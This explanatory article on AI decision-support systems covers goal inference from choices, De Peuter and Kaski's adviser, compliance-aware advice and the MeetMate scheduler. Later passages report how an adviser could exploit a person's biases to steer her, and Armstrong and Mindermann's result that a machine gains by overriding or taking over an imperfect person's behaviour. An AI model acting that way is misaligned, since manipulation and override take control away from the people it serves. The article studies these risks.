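# AI advisers and human deciders: how decision-support systems learn what a person wants, explain their suggestions, and fail

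## What it means to advise someone who decides

An AI adviser is a computer system that suggests an action or a correction to a person, who then decides what to do. A navigation app that proposes a route is an example. The person has final authority, which means they can accept, change or reject the suggestion before it takes effect.

Decision support is older than current AI. It grew out of studies of how organisations decide, done at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and became a research field in the mid-1970s. People use the phrase "assistive AI" more loosely, some for advisers in general and others for technology that helps disabled people move, type or speak. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a third sense, for a framework in which legally accountable bodies called Boards set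 and enforce a community's rules, and AI tools help them judge how reliable a piece of information or its author is. One model for these Boards is the editorial board of a scientific journal.

### One round of advice

A traveller has a free Saturday in a city she doesn't know, and an app suggests the art museum. She either goes there or ignores the app and walks along the coast. The day then turns out well or badly.

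*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same four steps in symbols. At round *t*, the environment supplies an input *x*, the system suggests an action *h(x)* that may be wrong, the person makes a decision *u*, and a reward *r* follows. The reward depends on her decision and on what the best action would have been, which she may never find out. It is reduced by things such as the time she spent deciding.

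The person begins the next round with a rough idea, formed in the last one, of where the adviser is reliable. That idea can become outdated. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who works for a year with a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. She learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she has no way of knowing this.

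In one experiment, paid workers played an online game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective over 150 rounds, with an AI suggesting the label. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. If the updated AI made its mistakes in new places, the workers did worse than they would have with the old one, because they had to relearn where it failed. The researchers had made the true labels random so that nobody could get better at the task itself. The result therefore concerns how people learn an AI's error pattern. An experienced doctor, who has other grounds for doubting a suggestion, might be affected less.

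### Who makes the last move

Many systems that look like advisers are not advisers. The easiest way to classify them is to ask who can still change what happens, and when.

When a machine gives advice, the person decides last and can still choose any option. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) gives the main argument for advice, which is that a bad suggestion usually does no damage because the person can ignore it. A machine that acts for someone whose goals it knows only roughly has to be more cautious, because it cannot count on her to catch its mistakes. De Peuter and Kaski add that their argument holds only if the person is likely to reject bad advice.

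A **restricted set of options** also leaves the final choice to the person, but the system has already removed some alternatives and she cannot restore them. If she can ignore the shortlist, it is only advice. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, warns that none of the options may fit the situation, and the user has nothing else to pick.

In **shared control**, the person's input and the machine's input merge into a single action. For example, when someone pushes a joystick to the left, a robot arm might move left and also a little forward, towards the cup that the software infers is the target. She has no chance to review a proposed movement and refuse it before the arm moves. De Peuter and Kaski class this as automation. The machine treats her commands as evidence about her goal and pursues that goal, so it doesn't have to follow the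 commands literally.

The last arrangement is **automation with an override**, in which the machine acts unless somebody stops it. The FAA chapter includes a version in which the user has a limited time to veto. An override helps only if the person can use it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, points to the automated flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner that suffered two fatal crashes. Pilots could in principle override the system, but the manual did not mention it, and they had no training in switching to manual control.

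The more familiar way to sort such systems is by degree of automation. The FAA chapter lists ten levels, from no assistance, through narrowing the choice to a few options and suggesting one, up to acting without any human intervention. For risky and uncertain tasks, it recommends going no further than suggesting. Ten-level scales began with Sheridan and Verplank's work on remotely operated undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' in-house AI agents. That scheme grades agents on a newer, five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An agent at the lowest level may propose actions unasked but carries them out only after the user approves. Feng and colleagues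 treat the level as a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be assigned the lowest one.

Shneiderman thinks that a single scale from human control to machine control has misled a generation of designers, and his own earlier writing, by implying that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, is heavily automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. His objection works well against the older scales but less well against Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent works without its user, so that more autonomy means less user involvement by definition. Asking who makes the final decision avoids most of this disagreement, since an adviser can do a lot of computation and still leave the decision to the person.

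### How a choice reveals a goal

To suggest something useful, the adviser needs an estimate of what the person wants. The standard machinery for this has three parts.

The first is a *reward function*, a rule that gives each option a number for how well it serves the person. The adviser's designers fix the general form of the rule and leave some numbers blank. For a day out, the blanks might be how much the traveller cares about art, the outdoors, and low ticket prices. These blanks are the goal parameters, written ω. The traveller has a rough sense of their values. The adviser starts with only a probability for each possible ω, called its belief.

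Next comes a model of how people choose. If people always took the best option, one choice would rule out every goal that it did not serve, and one slip would send the adviser badly wrong. The softmax choice rule is more forgiving. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the probability that a person with goals ω picks option *c* is

$$P(c \mid \omega) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\omega(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R_\omega(c')}}$$

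where $R_\omega(c)$ is the reward of the option and the sum runs over everything on offer. Better options are exponentially more likely, but worse ones keep some chance. The number β sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. The rule has several names. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it is also the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two things, the Bradley–Terry model. AI researchers often say "Boltzmann-rational".

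The last part is Bayes' rule, which turns a choice into a new belief:

$$P(\omega \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \omega)\,P(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} P(c \mid \omega')\,P(\omega')}$$

The adviser multiplies the old probability of each possible goal by how likely the observed choice would be under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the app considers just two possibilities, that the traveller mainly likes art or that she mainly likes the outdoors, and gives each a probability of one half. It offers the museum and the coastal walk. She picks the museum. With β = 1 and some invented rewards, the sum looks like this:

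| If she mainly likes | Reward of museum | Reward of walk | Chance she picks museum | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| The outdoors | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

With two options, only the difference in reward matters, so the first chance is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and the second is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The new belief in "art" is 0.88 × 0.5 divided by (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), or 0.77. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to 0.91. If the app assumed a more consistent traveller, with β = 3, the first choice alone would raise it to 0.95.

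So β matters a good deal, and the adviser usually has to guess it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs, also uses softmax as its standard choice model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the usual practice is to fix one β for all the data, and proposes adjusting it so that comparisons that probably reflect a bias count for less.

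Random slips are easier to handle than consistent biases. Suppose the walk starts on the far side of town and the traveller only considers places near where she already is. Then she would have picked the museum whatever she liked, and the app's jump to 0.77 is a mistake. De Peuter and Kaski handle this with a second set of unknowns, the bias parameters θ, which describe how a person's choices depart from what would serve her goals. Their adviser keeps a belief about both θ and ω. This cannot always work because, as they acknowledge, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, behaviour alone does not always determine which part of it comes from goals and which from bias.

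The softmax rule has respectable derivations as a description of how people choose. It follows exactly if a person perceives the value of each option with a random error of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution) and picks whatever looks best. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a person who settles for an option that is on average close enough to the best. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that softmax is not the only plausible model of noisy choice. The rule also has the odd property that the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. If a traveller is equally likely to choose a museum or a walk, and a second, near-identical museum is added, the rule gives the walk one chance in three, though most people would expect it to stay near one half.

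More generally, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the rule cannot explain what people do even when researchers know the reward, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour. In that case, the arithmetic in the table would still work, but the app would assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

### When the goal does not get through

All of this assumes that evidence about ω reaches the adviser. It can fail to in four quite different ways.

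*The person cannot put the goal into words.* De Peuter and Kaski consider this normal in design work. An architect can recognize a good plan for her client but could not write down the reward function. This is the mildest of the four failures, because an adviser can infer the goal from the person's choices instead, as in the museum example above.

*Sometimes no available action separates one goal from another.* Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person compares two routes to the same destination, one over the rug and one around it. Her answer gives information about the rug but none about the destination. Under Bayes' rule, if two goals make her choice equally likely, their relative odds stay the same however many times she answers. To separate the goals, she needs something different to do or to choose between. Researchers study this problem in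 assistance games, among other settings. These are mathematical models in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows it.

*The channel is too slow or too noisy.* The person knows what she wants and can signal it, but each signal takes a long time or often arrives garbled. Someone who types by eye movement or steers a cursor with brain signals may have this problem. In the formulas, a noisy channel acts much like a low β. With β = 0.1 in the traveller's example, her choice of the museum would raise the belief in "art" from 0.50 to only 0.54, and the app would need about eight such choices in a row to raise it as far as one choice did before. Time or a better device can fix this problem, but not the one with the rug.

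Some people cannot communicate at all when a decision is needed. An unconscious patient, for example, makes no choices that a system could use in Bayes' rule to infer what she wants. Any estimate has to come from what she said or did earlier, from people who know her, or from what similar patients wanted. She also cannot reject a wrong suggestion, so somebody else must have the final authority.

### Accepting and rejecting wrongly

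Even an adviser with a good estimate of the goal will sometimes be wrong, and the result then depends on how the person responds. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong suggestion, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one of several causes of overreliance. A tired or hurried person, for example, may accept a wrong suggestion without looking at any evidence. The FAA chapter divides the errors that come from automation bias into commission, where someone accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contradictory information, and omission, where the automation fails and the person does not notice.

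In Bansal and colleagues' sorting game, an AI that was right 80% of the time helped workers earn money only if they could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. A worker who always accepted could therefore expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. A worker who declined a suggestion got the right answer by other means and also earned nothing.

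In that game a label was either right or wrong, but a suggestion to a traveller is harder to judge. If she turns down the museum, she may have relied too little on a good suggestion, or the app may have misread what she likes, and her refusal alone doesn't show which. De Peuter and Kaski's adviser treats each reaction as evidence about both her goals and her biases, and adjusts its next suggestion accordingly.

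## A travel and stock adviser that learns from accepted and rejected suggestions

An adviser needs a model of why people refuse advice to learn from a refusal. De Peuter and Kaski developed one for a decision-maker who cannot state her goal and may reject advice that would have helped her. In their approach, called AI-advised decision-making, the adviser proposes one action at each step. The person has never faced this problem before, so the adviser has no past choices to study and must estimate her goals (ω) and biases (θ) while she works.

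Part of this approach appeared earlier in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007), which treated the person's goal as a hidden state. The program observes the person's actions, updates its estimate of the goal, and picks help that should reduce the total effort needed to reach it. According to De Peuter and Kaski, this line of work assumed that everything else about the person, including her biases, was known in advance.

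### Her own choice comes first

The model of the person has two steps. She begins by picking the best action she can think of. Each action *a* has a value $\hat{Q}(a)$, her estimate of the reward it will lead to, and she chooses by the softmax rule with consistency β₁. Then she looks at the suggestion *a′* and compares it with her own pick. The probability that she switches is

$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_2\left(\hat{Q}(a') - \hat{Q}(a)\right)}}$$

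She accepts a suggestion half the time when it looks exactly as good to her as her own pick. The switching temperature β₂ sets how reliably she takes whichever looks better to her. Biases enter through $\hat{Q}$, the values she computes from her own picture of the problem. That picture may leave out some options or misjudge others, so she can refuse a good suggestion without being careless.

Suppose β₂ is 1 and the app suggests the museum. Under goal A (she mainly likes art), the museum is worth 2 more than her own pick, and under goal B (she mainly likes the outdoors), it is worth 2 less. She accepts with probability 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. If the app initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5 and she rejects the suggestion, the probability it gives A drops to 0.12.

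Now add an even chance that she is someone who refuses whatever the app suggests. That gives four possible people:

| Goal | Refuses everything? | Belief before | Chance of a rejection | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A | Yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | No | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |

The belief in A, summed over the first two rows, is now 0.37. The rejection changed it much less than before because it also raised the app's belief that she refuses everything, from 0.50 to 0.67. An acceptance would have been far more informative, because it would have ruled out both cases in which she refuses everything and raised the belief in A to 0.88.

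A temperature of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. In De Peuter and Kaski's travel experiment, β₂ lies between 10 and 40, but trips score between 0 and 1, so the differences in value are small. With β₂ at 20, a gain of 0.1 produces the same 0.88. Instead of four possible people, their adviser keeps 1,024 complete guesses about goals and biases, and it changes the weight of each guess after every reaction.

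### Useful suggestions and informative ones

The suggestion with the largest expected gain is not always the best one to make first. Suppose the adviser again considers goals A and B equally likely, there are no refusers, and it can make two suggestions. A safe suggestion worth 1.2 under either goal has an expected gain of 0.92, because she accepts it with probability 0.77. The museum has an expected gain of only 0.76.

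But her reaction to the safe suggestion has the same probabilities under both goals, so the belief stays at one half. Two safe suggestions in a row earn 1.84. After she reacts to the museum, the belief is 0.88 for one goal or the other, and the adviser can follow up with something that suits the more likely goal. That second suggestion earns 1.52 on average, for a total of 2.28. The museum is therefore the better first suggestion, even though it earns less in its own round.

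Real problems have too many branches to work through by hand, so De Peuter and Kaski use a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many possible continuations. Each playout starts with one guess about the person, drawn from the program's current belief. The program simulates how such a person would react to a suggestion and what suggestion it would make next, then scores the result by that person's goals. Because the second suggestion can depend on the reaction to the first, the score of an informative suggestion includes the benefit of the better advice it makes possible.

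In the travel problem, the program ran 750,000 playouts and looked two suggestions ahead. One run of the experiment took about ten hours of processor time on average. In the 2014 version of their paper, Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help for a person with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast, exact general solution.

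### A day out among 100 sights

In the first experiment, a simulated traveller plans a day trip from 100 sights. Each sight has a location, a visiting time and an admission price, and may belong to one or more of 20 topics. Her goal parameters are the topics that interest her and roughly how much she will spend. A trip scores well if she spends much of the day at sights she likes and the tickets stay within her limit. Walking time adds nothing to the score, and once a trip passes 12 hours she can only remove sights. She adds or removes one sight at a time, and software works out the shortest route after each change.

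Roughly half the travellers had an anchoring bias, which here means they were reluctant to stray far from their existing plan. These travellers would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, however much they would have enjoyed it.

De Peuter and Kaski compared advising a traveller with letting her plan alone and with three forms of automation. One watched her plan for a while and then finished the plan for her. Another asked her to compare pairs of trips before it planned anything. The third planned by itself but could hand single steps back to her when it was unsure. The researchers measured trip quality against the number of interactions, counting each action she took and each question she answered.

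Over 75 runs, advice alone was significantly better than every alternative from 18 interactions on. It started slowly because the trip began empty and only the traveller could add to it. A hybrid that could also edit the trip directly was ahead from 8 interactions. Part of its advantage came from bypassing the traveller's anchoring, since it could add a distant sight to the route without asking her. However, she could not block its bad edits. In a separate set of 50 runs with no anchored travellers, advice alone was ahead after 9 interactions, and being able to edit gave no significant advantage.

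Estimating the bias helped. De Peuter and Kaski tested one version of the adviser that assumed nobody was anchored and another that assumed everybody was, and both were significantly worse than the standard version after 11 interactions. The standard version could tell whether a traveller was anchored with 95% accuracy after two interactions. The bias was easy to detect, though, because it took a single known form with a sharp boundary at 500 metres.

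The adviser estimated the traveller's goals slightly better than the automated methods did, but De Peuter and Kaski think the difference was too small to explain why its trips were better. They think it matters more that the traveller can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad automatic edit stays in the trip.

The acceptance rate rose over the first five interactions, as the estimates improved, and dropped after about ten, when the trip was filling up and few additions were worth making. The rate for random suggestions also dropped, so a run of refusals late in a task doesn't necessarily mean the adviser has become worse.

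### Managing stock

In the second experiment, a manager decides at each step how much of each of three products to make before she sees the demand. Sales bring a profit, unsold goods cost money to store, and unmet demand loses future business. The adviser does not know how much each of these matters to her. She is also biased, in that she plans for a single level of demand, the average plus θ standard deviations, instead of considering the whole range of possible demand. If θ is positive, she is an optimist and makes too much, while if it is negative, she is a pessimist and runs out.

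The experiment had 20 runs of 50 steps each. These are the mean scores, with standard errors:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 ± 11.7 |
| Automation that can hand steps back | 163.1 ± 8.7 |
| Inference, then automation | 165.6 ± 9.0 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 ± 8.3 |
| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 |
| Automation with the true goal known | 187.6 ± 7.6 |

Advice came within about two points of a machine that knew the goal from the start. The standard errors overlap, but each run used the same simulated manager for every method, and in this paired comparison advice did significantly better than every other method except the machine that knew the goal.

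The hybrid scored lower than advice alone, which is odd because extra options could not hurt a perfect planner with a correct model. The gap probably comes from the limited search or from errors in the belief.

Advice also requires the most effort from the manager, since she makes all 50 decisions herself. If she has time for only a few, the best method is to automate from the start, based on what managers typically want, without consulting her. The hybrid was best from 19 interactions until just before the end.

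Giving advice raised the score more than estimating the manager's bias did. An adviser that assumed an unbiased manager scored 175.5, about 50 points above the manager alone. Estimating the bias θ added another 10 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Simulated people

Both experiments used computer-simulated people, who followed the same two-step model that the adviser used to interpret them, with only small simplifications on the adviser's side. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the model of the person is wrong, and that nobody is likely to write a perfect model of humans. The results therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. No published test of this adviser with real users seems to have followed.

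Other studies have tested parts of De Peuter and Kaski's method with people. Fern and colleagues tried their earlier assistant, which inferred only goals, with people in two game-like tasks, and also on finding folders on a computer desktop. They found that it substantially reduced the user's effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robot learning, the system updated its estimate of what participants wanted after every comparison they made. Neither study tests whether a machine can separate a real person's biases from her goals in a few interactions, which is the new part of the method.

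### Whether people can ignore bad advice

The idea that bad advice is harmless predates De Peuter and Kaski. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied a model in which the person accepts an assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. The travel experiment meets this condition because De Peuter and Kaski set the switching temperature ten times as high as the consistency of the traveller's own choices, reasoning that comparing two options is easier than finding a good one among many. With the switching temperature β₂ at 20, she has a less than 2% chance of accepting a suggestion that would lower the trip's score by 0.2.

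That seems fair for a day out, where she can picture both options. It is much less plausible when the adviser knows more about the subject than she does, which is often why people want an adviser.

Even a careful person rejects only suggestions that look bad to her. The optimistic stock manager expects more demand than will come, so advice to make too much will look sensible to her. De Peuter and Kaski reply that the adviser can allow for such biases if its model includes them, but this protects only against biases that somebody thought to include.

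Experience doesn't always correct the problem. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a decision-maker who learns whether the machine was right only when she acts, for example by taking a biopsy. She can be rational and still never find out how good the machine is. In experiments, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that participants followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but still often followed the latter.

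De Peuter and Kaski also warn that a very accurate model of a person is a risk, because a machine could use it to weaken her control by exploiting her biases. Their experiment suggests how a program that knows a traveller will only add sights near her route could lead her across town through a series of nearby stops. This would be good advice if it took her to a garden she would love, but manipulation if a business had paid for her to end up there, even though she accepted every suggestion.

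### Separating goals from biases

The method depends on using a person's behaviour to separate what she wants from where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer can learn at most the resulting behaviour, *p(R)*. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

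The softmax rule gives a simple example. Reward enters the rule only through the product β*R*, which equals (−β)(−*R*). So a traveller who loves museums and tends to pick what she loves makes each choice with the same probability as one who hates museums and tends to pick what she hates. A better question would have helped the robot that could not tell where someone was heading from her answers about a rug, but observing more choices cannot distinguish these two travellers, because their probabilities match for every set of options.

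Favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the second traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to that length, so in any reasonable programming language the opposite pair is about as simple as the true one.

Some absurd accounts are even simpler, such as that she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, or that she wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable account must be longer than these, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. The result about the opposite pair does not depend on this conjecture.

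In Armstrong and Mindermann's less abstract poker example, Alice holds a full house, Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. Her call could mean that she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or that she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and judges from his manner that he has the better hand. In practice, people would find out which by watching what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies on a great many assumptions that people make about each other.

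They call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and cannot be learned from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But the assumptions are hard to write down, because judgements of rationality differ between cultures and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

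De Peuter and Kaski assume that β is always positive, which excludes a traveller who picks what she hates. They also assume that goals consist of topics and ticket prices, and that the only possible biases are the ones in the model, each with a known form. Under these assumptions, an adviser can identify anchoring in two interactions without contradicting the theorem.

The assumptions can still be wrong about a real person. Suppose a traveller refuses distant sights because her knee hurts. The model has no goal parameter for that, so the adviser will probably infer that she is anchored. The hybrid might then add the distant sights for her.

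Armstrong and Mindermann show that this incentive is general. They say that a machine *overrides* a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves them badly. One example is a system that shows manipulative adverts and then takes the sales as proof that people like the product. They also show that a machine designed to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward has a higher expected reward if it takes over her behaviour, if only to make her act more rationally. The hybrid does something similar on a very small scale when it adds sights that an anchored traveller would have refused.

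*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a machine can learn more by intervening than by watching. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from results that she may misperceive. The observer sees only which options she picks. If she misperceives results at a fixed rate, her choices look just like those of an unbiased person whose options have different success rates. For example, suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user notices only half of her successes. She behaves exactly like someone who sees every result but whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, so the observer can't tell the two apart however long it watches.

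Confirmation bias can be easier to detect, because it depends on what the person already believes. The observer picks an option the person is confident about and makes it fail several times in a row. Someone who discounts bad news will keep choosing it after an unbiased person would have given it up. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for users who learn by one particular rule, a long enough run of failures separates the two almost perfectly. They leave open whether watching alone could reveal this bias. The test also requires the machine to spoil someone's results on purpose, which would be hard to justify outside a research study. A suggestion that the person can refuse is a much gentler intervention, but the theorem does not cover it.

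### Advising people who often say no

A designer can also set aside the reasons for refusal and ask only how often it happens. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows the machine's recommended policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) a fraction α of the time and otherwise falls back on her old habits:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

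$\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what she did before, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is what actually happens. The machine should choose the recommendation that makes $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ as good as possible, and that recommendation may differ from the best policy.

In an invented example, the traveller's usual Saturday is worth 3, a museum visit is worth 4, and an island trip is worth 10 if she catches the last boat back and −100 if she misses it. She usually lingers over dinner, so she misses the boat unless she follows the app's advice to leave. If she always followed advice, the app should send her to the island. But if she follows each piece of advice 90% of the time, the island plan is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. That is worse than the 3 she gets without advice, while suggesting the museum yields 3.9. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove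 that even rare departures from a plan designed for perfect compliance can leave people arbitrarily worse off than they were under their old habits.

Real compliance can be much lower than 90%. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode the software's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Their changes raised profits on products that were still growing, where the software had little sales history, but lowered them on products in decline.

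At Alibaba's warehouses, workers sometimes packed orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software didn't account for whether items could fold or compress. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations that workers would probably overrule, which cut refusals by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. At both companies, some refusals were based on information that the software lacked, and a model with a single compliance rate treats them the same as refusals out of habit.

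*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the adherence rate vary with the situation and the suggestion, and allows the machine to give no advice. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty. The machine gives advice only when advising now, and advising well afterwards, is expected to improve the result by at least that penalty compared with leaving the person alone to the end. It gives none when the person is already doing well, or is doing badly but is unlikely to listen. A user who finds the penalty hard to set can instead limit the number of suggestions.

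They tested this on a small version of the video game *Flappy Bird*, in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player went after the nearest stars and another focused on avoiding walls. Both followed advice to climb steeply 70% of the time and other advice 90% of the time. The machine gave the star-collector almost no advice in the opening stretch, which had many stars and no walls, and gave the cautious player little advice in the stretch that was nearly all walls.

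The machine in this game has access to the score the player is trying to raise, so it learns only about her compliance when she refuses a suggestion. An adviser that also had to learn her goal would miss some evidence each time it made no suggestion.

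## A meeting scheduler that asks its user questions

When a person rejects a suggestion, the adviser has to guess what was wrong with it unless it lets her explain. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes MeetMate, a chat program that helps an office worker find a meeting time. A language model turns her remarks into constraints, and a separate search program, the solver, finds the times that fit them best. She then accepts a time or objects again.

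### One exchange

The organiser first fills in a form with the attendees, the length of the meeting and the period in which it should happen. MeetMate can see when each person is free, but not what their other meetings are about. It proposes a time that suits as many attendees as possible.

Suppose she replies that she has to meet before 11am. The language model receives her message, the chat so far and the current list of constraints, then chooses one of five actions: add a constraint, delete one, change a constraint's priority, write back to her, or run the solver for new times. Here it adds "meeting before 11am" and puts it at the top of the list because she wrote "have to". In one of the researchers' examples, a constraint that came with the words "if possible" went fourth on the list.

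Next, the model checks whether the program has the data to test the constraint. If she had asked to meet before her holiday, the check would fail, and MeetMate could ask her when she leaves.

If the check succeeds, the model writes a short function in Python that takes a possible time *t* and returns 1 if the time satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The solver scores every possible time and picks

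$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i w_i f_i(t)$$

where $f_i$ is the function for constraint *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights make a constraint near the top of the list count for more than everything below it. With three constraints, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would do this, because a time that meets only the first scores 4 and a time that meets only the other two scores 3.

The model then sums up the result in a sentence, for example that the time is before 11am on Tuesday but Anton cannot attend. If the organiser replies that Anton has to be there, the model moves his attendance to the top of the list, the solver runs again, and she gets a new suggestion. She makes the final decision, since she books the meeting herself by pressing a button.

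Because the solver picks the times, the language model cannot invent a free slot. But it can misstate what the user asked for, and the solver will then look for the wrong thing.

### What people asked for and what the program understood

Before building MeetMate, Lawless and colleagues ran a diary study at a large technology company. For a week, 64 employees wrote down how they would ask a chat program to schedule each of their meetings, and how they would respond to the times that an ordinary calendar tool suggested. They recorded 114 meetings and 211 preferences. The day or time accounted for 54% of the preferences. Others concerned rooms, breaks between meetings, or which colleagues mattered most.

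Of the first requests, 57% did not give the length of the meeting and 28% did not say when it should happen, so MeetMate uses a form for these details. The calendars also left out relevant facts, such as that someone had to collect a child from school or that a colleague's official working hours were not her real ones.

The researchers then used the diary preferences to test the language models on an invented company of 32 employees. GPT-4 correctly judged whether the program had the data for a constraint 79.8% of the time, and the older GPT-3 did so 81.8% of the time. Both did worse without an extra step that first shortened the remark to a plain constraint. GPT-4 did better at writing the code. Its functions ran 97.2% of the time, and when they ran, 95.8% of the meeting times they accepted met the preference, and they accepted 94.0% of the meeting times they should have. Newer models would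 probably make fewer mistakes.

Finally, ten people from the diary study used MeetMate to schedule meetings for a fictitious company. Lawless and colleagues deliberately made most of the tasks hard and did not report success rates, so the study shows how people used the program but not how well it works. They counted 14 errors by the language model, eight of them in the code it wrote. In one, the organiser asked for the meeting to start after 11am, but the function accepted only times before 11am.

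The participants could not see the code or the list of constraints, so they had to guess what had gone wrong. One asked for a meeting within 24 hours and got a wrong answer because of a reversed inequality sign. He concluded that the program counted the 24 hours in some unusual way. Another complained of having to write the same preference four different ways. People could not tell whether the program had misunderstood them or could not do what they wanted, and they had to send another message each time they tried to find out.

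Better models should reverse fewer signs, but some errors will remain. One participant asked for the afternoon, meaning from 1pm onward, while the function accepted any meeting that ended after noon. Both readings are reasonable, and the program could only have found out which one she meant by asking her.

### Choosing a question

MeetMate can ask for a fact that it lacks, but it does not calculate which question would help most. The usual measure for this is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If the possible goals have probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty in bits is

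$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a scheduler assigns equal probability to the organiser wanting Tuesday morning, Tuesday afternoon, Thursday morning or Thursday afternoon. Its uncertainty is 2 bits. If it asks "Tuesday or Thursday?", either answer leaves two equally likely goals, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question provides 1 bit of information.

"Is it Tuesday morning?" is a less informative question. A yes identifies her goal, but she will say yes only a quarter of the time. Otherwise three goals remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The expected uncertainty after her answer is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bit.

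Mistakes make answers less informative. If one answer in ten is wrong and she answers "Tuesday", the two Tuesday goals get a probability of 0.45 each and the two Thursday goals 0.05 each. That leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty, so her answer has removed only 0.53 bit.

But an informative answer isn't always useful. Suppose her colleagues are free at only two times, 10am on Tuesday and 10am on Thursday. She will accept a morning if she has to, so a meeting is worth 1 if it falls on the day she wants and 0 otherwise. If the scheduler asks nothing, it picks the right day half the time, so the expected value is 0.5.

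| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected result after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning or afternoon? | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Is it Tuesday morning? | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tuesday or Thursday? | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

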